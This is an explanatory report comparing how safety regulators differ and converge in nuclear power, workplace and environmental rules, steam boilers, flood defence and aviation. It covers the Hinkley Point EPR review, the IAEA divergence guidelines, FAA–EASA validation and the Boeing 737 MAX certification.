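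The figures for concrete are a better guide to the regulator's influence on the buildings. NNB GenCo told ONR that the main construction contract needed about 21% more concrete than the company had estimated in 2010. ONR estimates that changes agreed during its assessment required less than 5% more concrete and steel. It attributes much of the rest to ground conditions, new buildings for the site and improvements the developer chose to make.

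There is no public figure for the cost of the British changes. ONR accepts that they took more effort than EDF and AREVA had expected, and the developer described replacing the reactor's insulation as a "multi-year recovery project". The cost of the reviews themselves is easier to estimate. *A Framework for International Regulatory Efficiency to Accelerate Nuclear Deployment* (Carson, Nichols and Mirmiran, 2023) puts the regulator's fees at about $60 million per country and the manufacturer's own work at $180 million to $240 million. Four separate reviews could therefore cost more than $1 billion, excluding any changes to the buildings. This is an industry estimate, and the figure for the manufacturer's work is based on an assumption that a manufacturer spends three or four times as much as it pays in fees.

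### Four ways in which regulators diverge

One regulator could save much of this expense by reusing another's review. The IAEA's 2026 *Guidelines for Assessing the Impact of Divergence* set out four kinds of difference that can hinder this. The same scheme might also suit governments that want to share AI test results. In the guidelines, the "source" regulator has already reviewed the design, and the "recipient" wants to use that review.

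| Kind of divergence | Example | Impact on reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and detail | The source checked the design against milder earthquakes than the recipient's country expects | High for gaps in scope, low for detail |
| Application format and contents | The recipient requires set chapters that the original application lacks | High if the recipient is prescriptive, medium if it is goal-setting |
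| Codes and standards | The designers used an American engineering code and the recipient prefers a French one | High |
| Regulatory expectations | The recipient wants a backup that is more independent of the main system | High |

Differences in codes can be a serious obstacle even when neither code is safer. Carson gives the example of welding. The French code for mechanical components requires workshops to qualify for the work, while the American code has no such provision. A supplier that has made sound parts for years under the American code might have to qualify before selling the same parts to a plant that follows the French one.

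Expectations are harder to determine because regulators can interpret the same IAEA standard differently. They differ, for example, on safety classes, which determine how strictly each component must be designed, made and tested. The IAEA asks countries to classify components by their function and importance to safety, but each country decides how many classes to have and what separates one from the next.

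Suppose a pump circulates chilled water to cool a room of safety equipment. The source regulator puts the pump in class 3 because it only supports the equipment that protects the reactor. The recipient regulator reasons that this equipment would soon fail without cooling, and puts the pump in class 2.

National rules often tie each safety class to particular code requirements, so the manufacturer now has to show that the existing pump is as good as one built to a stricter part of the engineering code, or redesign it. The original tests may also be insufficient, because a class 2 pump may have to keep working through a stronger earthquake, or in hotter and more humid conditions, than those tests covered.

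The recipient may also require a second pump, perhaps of a different type and in a separate room. That pump needs space, power and cables, which can change the layout of the building. The buyer has to rewrite the purchasing documents and may need a new supplier. The manufacturer must also revise its safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, because the source regulator approved the pump under the class 3 rules. The recipient cannot simply adopt that approval, even though the original pump works as it did before.

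Manufacturers met similar problems in British reviews of American and Japanese reactors. The standby diesel generators in Westinghouse's AP1000 were in a class below the three main safety classes in the United States but in class 2 in Britain. Japan put the cooling system for the spent-fuel pool of the ABWR, a boiling-water reactor, in class 3. Its engineers reasoned that another system could supply water and that operators would have plenty of time to act. British practice called for a class 1 system, so the manufacturer, Hitachi-GE, added another cooling circuit.

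### May engineers assume that a pipe will leak before it breaks?

One of the deepest disagreements between regulators is over the large pipes that carry hot water under high pressure. Some regulators accept a "leak before break" argument, in which designers calculate how a crack would grow and try to show that the pipe would leak detectably long before it broke. Operators could then shut the reactor down in time, so the designers need not protect the plant against every effect of a sudden, complete break.

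Other regulators tell designers to assume the worst case, a "double-ended guillotine break", in which the pipe snaps right through and water pours out of both ends. Loviisa's designers set the pressure its containment must withstand by assuming a complete break in the main pipe. These regulators may make an exception for components of the highest reliability, but they want evidence beyond what the normal engineering code requires. The IAEA calls this approach "break preclusion" and warns that a leak-before-break case accepted in one country will often fail to satisfy a regulator that follows it.

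The main disagreement is over how far to trust a calculation about a rare event. A leak-before-break argument fails if a crack can weaken most of the pipe's circumference before any water escapes, or if the detectors miss the leak. But if the calculation is right, extra protection against a complete break adds cost but very little safety.

ONR had a similar argument with EDF and AREVA over the pool that stores used fuel. The companies had left certain leaks out of their analysis because they thought the parts were extremely unlikely to fail. ONR said that such arguments needed rigorous support and that the companies should not use them to avoid asking what would happen if the parts did fail. Work on the pool led to extra barriers and to changes around the tube that fuel passes through. ONR acknowledged that the design drew on extensive French operating experience, so much of the dispute was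 about what counted as proof.

For the most critical components, such as the reactor pressure vessel, Britain and France each require some evidence that the other does not. Britain requires extra tests of how well the metal resists cracking and proof that inspectors can find dangerous defects. France's additional requirements include checks that the metal in parts of the vessel is uniform.

### Safer, or only different?

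"A neutron in North America is the same as a neutron in Europe," Carson and two colleagues wrote in Nuclear Engineering International, yet regulators assess the risks very differently. According to the 2021 study, many of the resulting changes had "no clear impact on overall safety". Its best example is the ABWR, for which Britain required high-efficiency filters on ventilation outlets where Japan allowed simpler ones. The stricter requirement reduced the annual public dose by 0.1 microsieverts, a thousandth of the 100 microsieverts a year that Finland allowed for people living near its plants in the 1980s. Hitachi-GE argued that the benefit was tiny, but the British regulators still required the filters.

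Differences can also make plants less safe. An ABWR in Britain would have needed its own operating procedures and training, so its operators would have learned less from ABWRs elsewhere. Manufacturers would also benefit less from having built the same thing before.

But the study's own cases don't all support its complaint. It says that differences in safety class had "no meaningful impact" on safety, yet also that the ABWR's additional cooling circuit let the system survive the failure of any single part. It concedes that the new filter casings reduced workers' exposure and that moving the ABWR's emergency generators into separate buildings improved the design. The four reactor manufacturers that supplied the cases also had reason to remember the changes they resented.

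ONR wrote its report in response to press coverage rather than this study, but it addresses much of the same complaint. ONR concludes that the changes were proportionate and that its approach was "broadly consistent" with that of other regulators. It notes that the hardwired backup now also protects Hinkley against cyberattacks. ONR had also questioned the fibrous insulation around the reactor, because loose fibres could clog the filters that emergency cooling depends on. NNB GenCo eventually replaced almost all of it with metal insulation. Other modern reactors had already moved away from fibre, and EDF has since adopted a similar solution for the EPR2, its next French design.

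British law also allowed the companies to refuse a change if its cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit. According to ONR, they never made that argument, even after the costs rose. This weakens the complaint about Hinkley, although a company in the middle of a long review may accept an expensive change rather than risk further delay.

The evidence for ONR's conclusion is strongest for the insulation and the control systems. Three regulators independently objected to the same fault in the control systems. The evidence is weaker for ventilation, because ONR only assumes that the French and Finnish plants received a comparable analysis. The British changes probably made the EPR somewhat safer, but nobody has measured by how much, or shown that the money could not have bought more safety elsewhere.

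Regulators have accepted part of the industry's case. In March 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators signed an agreement to cooperate in reviewing new reactor designs, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, though each kept its independence. ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) says that a design should need a generic assessment only once, and that Sizewell C, the next British EPR, can build on Hinkley's safety case.

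### Why the regulators disagreed

Carson found that the size of the design changes did not depend on how prescriptive a regulator was, though a handful of cases chosen by manufacturers can't establish this firmly. Britain sets safety goals rather than prescriptive rules, which could make a foreign design easier to accept, but a goal such as "reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable" also leaves room for disagreement about what is reasonable. Carson adds that the answer can depend on individual inspectors, so a particular British demand may not be typical of Britain.

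Local circumstances explain some of the differences. Japan put the ABWR's emergency generators inside the strong reactor building because of earthquakes, while Britain worried more that one fire or aircraft crash could destroy them all. Familiarity with existing plants also matters. When ONR questioned the EPR's insulation, it could point to Sizewell B, a British plant that used metal foil.

The IAEA traces differences in expectations to a "deep-seated national regulatory culture" and to national experience and law. Comparing countries can't easily separate these three factors, because each country has its own version of all of them. Russian exports suggest that a buyer's institutions matter a great deal. In 2021 Russia was supplying VVERs to seven countries, and according to Carson only Finland and Hungary required designs adapted to their own regulators' rules. The other five agreed to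 plants that met Russian requirements. Finland and Hungary both wanted an additional, different protection system, much as the British and Finnish regulators had for the EPR.

Since 2016, new Russian designs have also included such a system at home, although regulators still disagree about the details. A habit based only on values learned in childhood and training would probably have taken longer to change.

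## Do different national styles of regulation protect people differently?

Reactor accidents are too rare to show which country's regulator protects people best. Workplace injuries, dirty air and burst boilers are much more common, so researchers have used them to study whether countries that regulate differently also protect people differently. They try to separate regulatory style from strictness, which is how much protection a rule requires (for example, how much benzene a factory may leave in the air).

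National styles of regulation became easier to compare around 1970, when many rich countries passed laws against the same hazards. *Environmental Goals and Science Policy*, a review published by the US National Academies, found an "overall symmetry of responses" to pollution, with similar laws on emissions, waste and toxic substances. Researchers could then compare how officials applied these laws.

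### Similar rules, different enforcement

*Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (Kelman, 1981) compared the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) with Sweden's Worker Protection Board, the agencies responsible for workplace safety. Among industrial democracies, Sweden had the strongest unions and the United States the weakest. Sweden's socialists had also governed from 1932 to 1976. Prime Minister Olof Palme called dangerous workplaces a failure of capitalism, while President Gerald Ford called OSHA an example of over-regulation. These differences would suggest stricter rules in Sweden.

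Kelman found that OSHA and its Swedish counterpart made quite similar rules, and that both tended to choose the more protective option. But OSHA punished firms far more and controlled its inspectors much more tightly. Lawyers and courts took part in writing and enforcing the rules in the United States but had almost no role in Sweden.

We can infer little about how many workers are hurt from a country's style of regulation. *Occupational Fatality Risks in the United States and the United Kingdom* (2014) notes that very few careful studies compare workplace deaths across countries, and fewer still try to explain the differences. A country with more logging and mining will have more deaths even under the same regulation.

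*Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen, compared the laws, institutions and decisions on particular substances that made up toxic chemical regulation in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. American agencies gave priority to chemicals that cause cancer and built testing and risk-assessment programmes that the Europeans did not match. The American agencies also had to defend their science in public and in court, while European officials relied more on expert committees and private consultation. Yet the four countries often ended up with broadly similar controls.

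One reason the extra science didn't produce much stricter rules may be that it gave each side more to argue about. Brickman observes in *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* that turning to science often seems to inflame disputes over chemicals such as DDT.

David Vogel's 1986 book on pollution control compared Britain's quiet inspectors with America's litigious agencies, and he similarly judged the two approaches about equally effective. But in *Exceptional Regulation*, a review of Vogel's book and one other, Melnick (1986) took recent research to show that American regulation was "far more stringent" than Western Europe's, as well as more adversarial. Both can be true, because a strict limit that a company fights in court for five years may clean up no more than a milder one it accepts at once.

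All these studies compare different firms as well as different regulators, which weakens them. Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* avoids this problem with ten case studies, each following one multinational company doing the same kind of business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. The subjects included factory waste in Japan, air permits for German car plants, and landfills in Britain and the Netherlands. With some exceptions, the American system cost the companies much more money and delayed them much longer. The case studies also suggest, more tentatively, that it often protected the public no better.

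That result may not hold for small firms. Large companies care about their reputations, and some apply one standard everywhere. A pollution consultant told the researchers in 1996 that probably three-quarters of big American-based firms required their foreign subsidiaries to match the environmental performance of their American operations. If so, the companies were reducing some of the differences between countries.

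Dutch asbestos disease seems to count against the view that the cooperative style protects people just as well. Kagan and Axelrad report that in the 1970s and 1980s, Dutch workers had five to ten times the American rate of asbestos-related disease. Dutch workers filed fewer than ten lawsuits over it between 1981 and 1991, because a public programme compensated them, while Americans had filed about 200,000 claims by 1992. The lawsuits are unlikely to explain the lower American rate, because asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear. Most of the people who fell ill in 1980 had breathed in the fibres long before the wave of litigation. The gap in protection was real, but it probably resulted from conditions in factories and shipyards from the 1940s to the 1960s.

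### Did Europe and the United States change places?

Vogel later moved away from the idea of fixed national styles. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), which covers five decades of health, safety and environmental regulation, he found that American rules were generally stricter and more innovative from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe has led since then. He attributed the change to shifts in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria officials used to judge policies. According to a summary of the book from the Scholars Strategy Network, multinational firms now follow European product standards in all their markets, and some American states have copied European rules. European rules may therefore protect Americans who use products that the federal government barely regulates.

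Vogel built his case on detailed histories of selected risks. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, had already tested an earlier version of the claim on a random sample. They compiled 2,878 separate risks from 403 published lists and drew 100. Two researchers then judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004.

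| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

After about 1990, European rules became slightly stricter relative to American ones, especially for ecological risks. But only five of the hundred risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, and one switched the other way. The average changed so little that a complete switch on three to six risks would have produced the change.

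*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) criticises Vogel for generalising from the most visible cases. Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism. The paper also disputes one of his explanations, that the American use of cost-benefit analysis held back new rules after 1990, because Presidents Carter and Reagan had introduced it at least a decade earlier and the European Union adopted something similar from 2001.

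The random sample also has problems. Hammitt and colleagues scored rules as written and ignored enforcement. They gave trivial and deadly risks the same weight. When they could not tell which side was stricter, they recorded a tie, and they had found no regulation at all for 12 of the 33 risks scored as equal. To score Europe, they considered the strictest country's rules as well as EU law, which may overstate the protection that most Europeans had. Their data also stop in 2004, two years before the EU adopted REACH, its main law on chemicals.

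Even so, the critics have better evidence on whether there was a general reversal. Vogel may still be right about the prominent risks he chose, and his cases could be a better guide to a hazard that dominates the news than an average over a hundred mostly obscure risks. Neither side thinks that a fixed national attitude to risk determines how strict the rules are. Wiener and Rogers (2002) concluded in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* that the particular risk mattered more than the national system.

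### Four ways to stop a boiler exploding

Steam boilers have a much longer record, which includes counts of explosions. A boiler holds steam under pressure and can burst with enough force to wreck a building if its metal is too thin or has corroded.

France started with mathematics. In 1823 the interior minister, having heard of explosions in Britain and America, banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists protested, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, describes the result, which included an 1828 formula for the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall:

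t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, therefore needed a wall 10.2 millimetres thick. State mining engineers checked the outside of each boiler once a year.

Britain left boiler safety to owners. According to Fressoz, Parliament rejected a bill on steamboat boilers in 1817, and the first regulations for factory boilers came only in 1902. In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester industrialists founded an inspection association, partly to avert government regulation. Few owners joined, but its chief engineer left to start an insurance company in 1859, and boiler insurance spread. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers. They inspected them for corrosion five times a year, once from the inside.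 One company charged 17 shillings a year for the inspections and only 3 for the insurance.

The contrast was partly due to timing. France had about 200 steam engines in the early 1820s, so it could set a standard before the machines spread, but Britain already had thousands of boilers that would not have met any new rule. Fressoz also points to French confidence in applied mathematics and to British owners' hostility to inspectors on their property. French mining engineers tended to blame workers for accidents, since a worn-out boiler would have reflected badly on their own inspections, while British insurers blamed the owners, who might then buy a policy.

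Germany made boiler inspection compulsory, and owners' associations, the forerunners of today's TÜV testing companies, carried out much of the work. The United States had no general standard for factory boilers, and its main boiler insurer had too few customers to have the effect that insurers had in Britain.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers, 1882–92 | Deaths per 10,000 boilers, 1882–92 |
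|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The British and French explosion rates in the table are almost the same, but France had relaxed its rules by then, so the table does not compare opposite policies. The two rates were also similar in the 1860s, at about 6 per 10,000, when the French system was only beginning to change. Within Britain, though, insured boilers exploded at about a third of the national rate in the 1860s, and Fressoz thinks uninsured ones were more dangerous than the average French boiler. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. But explosions fell across Britain in the 1870s as inspection spread, even though more factories were using steam, so the insurers probably helped.

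The American figures do not fit the idea that every style protects about equally well. Fressoz partly blames the high American explosion rate on cheap boilers in remote sawmills. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reports 170 explosions in the previous year, 47 of them in sawmills and other woodworking mills. If that share held for the next decade, all the other American boilers together would still have exploded about three times as often as British ones. The United States lacked regular inspection, whether by officials, insurers or owners' associations.

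Gas lighting had a different outcome in the same two countries. French rules of the 1820s required proper guide rods and fireproof materials for gasometers, the large tanks that store gas. The owners of one London gasworks stored gas in old beer barrels. After an explosion that killed 12 people in 1865 and years of public complaint, London set up a Board of Gas in 1872 and adopted practices France had introduced half a century earlier. A construction rule can prevent a gasometer made of beer barrels, which is dangerous from the start, but a formula for new boilers cannot detect the wear that often makes a boiler dangerous later.

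The boiler systems eventually converged. France dropped its thickness rule and yearly state inspections in 1865, under pressure from industrialists. From 1880 it required a yearly internal and external inspection but did not specify who had to do it, and owners' associations on the Manchester model did some of the inspections. In the United States, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a construction code in 1914. The states then formed the National Board to enforce it, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The American system combined a private society's rules with public inspectors, which made it different from both the early French system and the British one.

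### Keeping the water out, or preparing for it

Flood protection is the clearest case of two rich countries choosing very different levels of safety. Bijker (2007), in *Dikes and Dams, Thick with Politics*, reports that American engineers designed levees for a "hundred year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. This was a professional norm without legal force. Dutch law, approved unanimously by parliament, set the standard at 1 in 10,000 per year. Over fifty years, the chance of a flood that exceeds the standard is about 40% under the American norm and 0.5% under the Dutch law.

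Bijker compared two histories of coastal engineering, one American and one Dutch, that engineers had written for a 1996 conference. His father wrote the Dutch one. The American history focuses on prediction, warning, evacuation and insurance, and presents floods as inevitable, while the Dutch history is about keeping the sea out. Bijker concludes that the two countries have different "technological cultures", by which he means different ways of handling vulnerability and risk.

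Two articles by engineers are weak evidence for a national culture, and geography is a simpler explanation for much of the contrast. Large parts of the Netherlands lie below sea level, so a broken dike can threaten the whole country, whereas a broken levee in Louisiana does not threaten the whole United States. Bijker concedes in a footnote that the Netherlands has no hurricanes. In *American and Dutch Coastal Engineering*, his companion article on Hurricane Katrina, he gives more weight to the two approaches to risk than to any structural or human weakness. Yet investigators found that several of New Orleans' floodwalls gave way before the water reached the top, so those walls did not meet even the lower American standard.

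In February 1953 the sea broke through the dikes in Zeeland and drowned 1,835 people. The Dutch then adopted their famous standard and a plan to close almost all the tidal outlets in the south-west. The plan was more forceful than the advice Dutch engineers liked to quote from a sixteenth-century dike official, which was to persuade the sea gently. By the 1970s environmentalists were objecting, and engineers built a barrier across the last outlet, the Oosterschelde, that stays open except in storms. Dutch engineers had changed their methods twice within about thirty years while still aiming to keep the water out.

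Practice has not always matched the law. *Dutch dealings with the Delta* notes that some of the defences are weaker than they should be, although the public regards its protection as absolute. Newer Dutch standards also vary by place, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 30,000 years, according to Maine Sea Grant, an American coastal research programme. The lowest standard, 1 in 100, is the same as the old American one.

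### How long styles last and when rules get stricter

Kagan and Axelrad argue that countries find it easier to agree on the content of rules than on procedures, penalties and the role of courts, where national habits are firmly established. Lahusen (2000) gives this some support in *The Good Government*, finding that cooperation between regulators and firms seemed to be spreading in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, but that each country organised it differently.

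However, even deeply rooted styles of regulation tend to last for decades rather than centuries. Kagan's earlier work showed that the combative American style mostly dates from the 1960s. France gave up detailed boiler rules after about forty years, and some European executives now complain that regulation from Brussels is becoming more formal. One study that Kagan and Axelrad cite found that land-use disputes reached court as often in France and Germany as in the United States.

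A country also doesn't regulate everything in the same style. Congress regulated steamboat boilers in 1838, fourteen years before Britain did, but did not regulate factory boilers. American distrust of government presumably applied to both, but steamboats carried paying passengers between states, where federal power was clearer, while factory boilers mostly endangered the workers beside them.

Disasters often make rules stricter, as the Zeeland flood did, but not always. France regulated boilers before one had exploded there. Britain had the worst epidemic of mad cow disease, yet Wiener and colleagues count the disease among the risks on which the United States became more cautious than Europe. An 1865 explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,500 people but had little effect on regulation. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says that a country preoccupied with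 recovering from the Civil War cared little about a full investigation.

The link between strong unions and tougher American job-safety enforcement suggests that it matters who is frightened and whether they have influence. In 1820s Paris, the people complaining about steam and gas were prosperous neighbours who feared for their property as well as their lives, and they got safety rules within a few years.

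## How did aviation come to share one set of safety rules, and where do countries still differ?

Aviation has gone much further than nuclear power towards a single set of safety rules, and its regulators routinely accept each other's approvals. An airliner may land in three countries in a day, and each government wants to know that it is safe, whereas a reactor stays in one country, so its neighbours can leave most of the checking to the local regulator. Aviation regulators still disagree on many technical details, and in March 2019 they disagreed in public about whether the new Boeing 737 MAX was fit to fly.

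### The Chicago Convention and its audits

The treaty behind the shared system is the 1944 *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*. It recognises each state's sovereignty over its own airspace, and a foreign airline needs that state's permission to run a scheduled service there. An aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country must give it a certificate of airworthiness before it flies abroad. Other members must recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as the international minimum. They may inspect the aircraft and its papers when it lands. These rules do not apply to military, customs or police aircraft.

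The Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency, to set minimum standards. Members promised to seek as much uniformity as was practicable, but Article 38 lets a state keep a rule that differs from a standard if it notifies ICAO immediately.

ICAO once hoped to have aircraft certified in international categories, but it gave up that idea in 1956. According to the foreword to its airworthiness standards, which GlobalSpec reproduces, they would be broad minimum standards and would not replace national codes. National authorities continued to set the detailed rules for wings, brakes and engines.

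Since 1999 ICAO has also audited governments to see whether they apply its standards. Auditors ask a fixed set of questions in eight areas, including airworthiness, pilot licensing and accident investigation. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which its performance is satisfactory, according to the South African law firm Deneys. ICAO publishes the results, so anyone can compare countries. ICAO reports that the average score for 2022 to 2024 was 68.67%, and the average for accident investigation was only 56.05%.

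These scores are a poor guide to the risk of boarding an aircraft, because the audits examine a government's laws, staff and procedures. New Zealand scored 70.05% in 2025, less than in its previous audit, yet the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reports that the auditors found no significant safety issues. South Africa's preliminary score in April 2026 was 95.12%, which does not show that its flights are safer than New Zealand's. Some results are also old. ICAO carried out only 20 audit activities in 2025, and Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Insight*, its audit newsletter, quote a senior official who wants to explore an expiry date for past results. ICAO has trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish safety processes that people use from those that exist only on paper.

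### How American and European regulators check each other's work

A certificate of airworthiness covers one aircraft. Before any aircraft of a new model can receive this certificate, a regulator must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer's home regulator does this first, and importing countries usually issue their own approval afterwards, which is called validation. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

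EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*, which it agreed with the FAA, set out three routes for approving something the other agency has already approved.

| Route | What the importing regulator does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Nothing; the first approval counts in both places | Minor design changes, repairs, many spare parts |
| Streamlined validation | Issues its own approval without a technical review | Routine larger changes |
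| Technical validation | Reviews selected parts of the design, then issues its own approval | New airliners, unusual features |

If Boeing makes a minor change to a cabin bracket, the FAA checks it against both American and European requirements, and the change is then valid in Europe without EASA reviewing it. If Boeing instead replaces cockpit knobs with a touch screen, the change falls under a "safety emphasis item", one of a published list of subjects that EASA wants to review itself. EASA may then ask how the screen affects the pilots' workload and whether they could touch it by accident.

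The two agencies call each other "competent and mature authorities" in the FAA's *Simplified Validation Process for CS/Part 23/27 Low-Risk Products*, which covers small aircraft and helicopters. They agree to rely heavily on each other's work and to save their own engineers for innovative or riskier projects. Nuclear regulators have only begun to rely on each other's work in this way.

### What pushed countries together

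Countries needed a treaty because no airline could run an international service if every country on the route demanded a different aircraft. But a low common minimum was enough to meet that need, and ICAO settled for one in 1956. The need to cross borders therefore doesn't explain why the American and European codes later became so similar in detail.

Manufacturers had more to do with that. A company that sells the same aircraft everywhere pays for every difference between regulators. The FAA (1982) justified its agreements with other countries by warning that manufacturers would otherwise face a "substantial, unnecessary burden" of repeated tests and analysis for each importing country. Aviation Today (2017) reported that companies and trade associations had worked with the FAA and EASA for years to reduce duplicate tests, and that a revision of the procedures that year would increase acceptance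 without technical review. Agreement was probably easier because only a few firms make large airliners, so two regulators could settle most of the important questions.

Accidents also bring regulators together. Under the Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes holds the inquiry and shares the findings with the country of registration, which may send observers. One such inquiry exposed a disagreement that nobody had noticed, because the American and European rules on showing pilots the position of the flaps use the same words. EASA (2025) notes in its list of emphasis items that the FAA accepted the position of the cockpit lever as sufficient, while EASA wanted a signal from the flaps themselves. The difference is still on the list, so the investigation did not settle it. The low audit scores for accident investigation suggest that many countries contribute little to this shared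 learning.

Insurers helped to spread inspection among British boiler owners, but there is less evidence that they made national aviation rules converge. They have a reason to favour common standards, because they pay for a lost aircraft wherever it crashes. A better-documented private influence is the safety audit run by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. In 2025, airlines on the audit's register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA figures republished by InTravelReport (2026). Part of that gap must come from which airlines sign up, since a well-run airline will find the audit easier to pass.

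Governments can also keep foreign aircraft out. Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of airlines that it bars on safety grounds, so an airline that wants to fly there has to satisfy European inspectors. Governments can also set conditions on a particular model. When EASA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in 2021, it required foreign airlines to "implement equivalent requirements, including aircrew training" before flying the aircraft into its territory. Airlines based outside Europe had to meet these conditions even if their own regulators had asked for less.

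The Soviet Union had its own manufacturers, customers and airworthiness code, and it joined ICAO only in 1970. Its designers had little reason to adopt Western rules until they wanted Western buyers. In 1999 the FAA issued a type certificate for the Ilyushin Il-96T, a freighter based on a late Soviet airliner. It had American engines and cockpit electronics, much as the Loviisa plant had a Soviet reactor and Western controls, but it never entered series production in that form. EASA certified a freighter version of the Tupolev Tu-204 with British engines in 2008. For older Soviet types already in service in countries that joined the European Union, EASA could write a specification for the individual type instead of requiring a full certificate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EASA suspended its certificates for several Russian designs. Their engineering had not changed, so the shared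 system evidently depends on political relations as well as technical agreement.

### Where the rules still differ

EASA's list of emphasis items, revised as recently as December 2025, runs to 20 pages for large aircraft alone. Some entries concern requirements that exist on only one side. For instance, EASA wants manufacturers to consider the last moments before touchdown and the stop on the runway for an aircraft that has lost all its engines, and American rules have no equivalent. Other entries come from different readings of the same text, as with the flap indicator. The FAA and EASA also had identical wording on certain operating tests, but only EASA thought the tests should cover flaps and similar devices.

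In most of these examples EASA asks for more than the FAA does, partly because the list is EASA's own record of what it wants to check on American aircraft. It would not include subjects on which American rules are stricter, so it can't show which side is safer overall. It does show that after decades of cooperation the two regulators still interpret rules differently, even where they have agreed on identical wording.

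### May the computer overrule the pilot?

The best-known difference in aviation is between Airbus and Boeing. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers on the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, enforce firm limits. If the pilot pulls the side-stick all the way back, they raise the nose only as far as they can without stalling the wing or overloading the structure. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, which entered service in 1995, has softer limits. The control column becomes harder to pull as the aircraft approaches the edge of its safe range, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

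Airbus's approach lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead pull back on the controls as hard as he likes without judging how much force the aircraft can take. Supporters of Boeing's approach reply that no designer can foresee every emergency. They often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive with roughly twice the force the aircraft was designed for, which bent the wings but saved everyone on board. An Airbus supporter could answer that limits on banking might have prevented the dive.

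Firm limits also depend on working sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the computers turned off their stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the sea. Neither approach is clearly safer overall.

It's doubtful that the contrast is a national one, with European engineers trusting a well-designed system and Americans trusting the individual. The F-16, an American fighter that first flew in 1974, had a side-stick and firm computer limits more than a decade before the A320. Airbus's earlier airliners, the A300 and A310, had conventional control columns. Airbus was also a joint venture of French, German, British and Spanish firms, so it isn't obvious which country's culture the A320 would reflect.

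Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have approved both designs without deciding which company was right. The usual rules assume that a pilot can always use the full lift of the wings, but on some aircraft the computers hold part of it back. To be certified, such an aircraft may need a "special condition", according to EASA's list. This is an extra requirement to ensure that the aircraft can still turn or climb sharply enough to avoid an obstacle.

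The companies and their circumstances explain the difference in cockpit design better than nationality does. Airbus was a newcomer that could offer airlines a new cockpit and keep it in every later model, so that pilots could switch between models easily. Boeing had thousands of aircraft in service and customers whose pilots were used to a control column. A study of these two firms alone could not separate nation from company, since each continent had only one, but the F-16 and the early Airbuses point to the company. How engineers design cockpits is also a separate question from how crews behave in them, which is the subject people usually cite Korean Air to discuss.

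Boeing did not always follow its own philosophy either. The 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down while the pilots were trying to pull it up.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in June 2012 for approval of the MAX as a new version of the 737, which was first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, only the changed parts of a design, and anything those changes affect, need a fresh assessment. The MAX had larger engines in a slightly different position, which tended to lift the nose in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically adjusted the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle using one sensor at a time.

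Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's checking. American law lets the FAA delegate such work to a manufacturer, and most regulators elsewhere delegate too. After the crashes, an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the approval. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), did not object to delegation itself but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing had first designed the system for steep turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, making it much more aggressive, but nobody fully updated the safety documents to match. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decides on training was not fully aware of the system. The panel was also told of signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

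The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017, and other regulators followed. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, looked more closely than most at what pilots needed to know. ANAC (2019) says that in January 2018 it required training on MCAS before any Brazilian airline could fly the aircraft.

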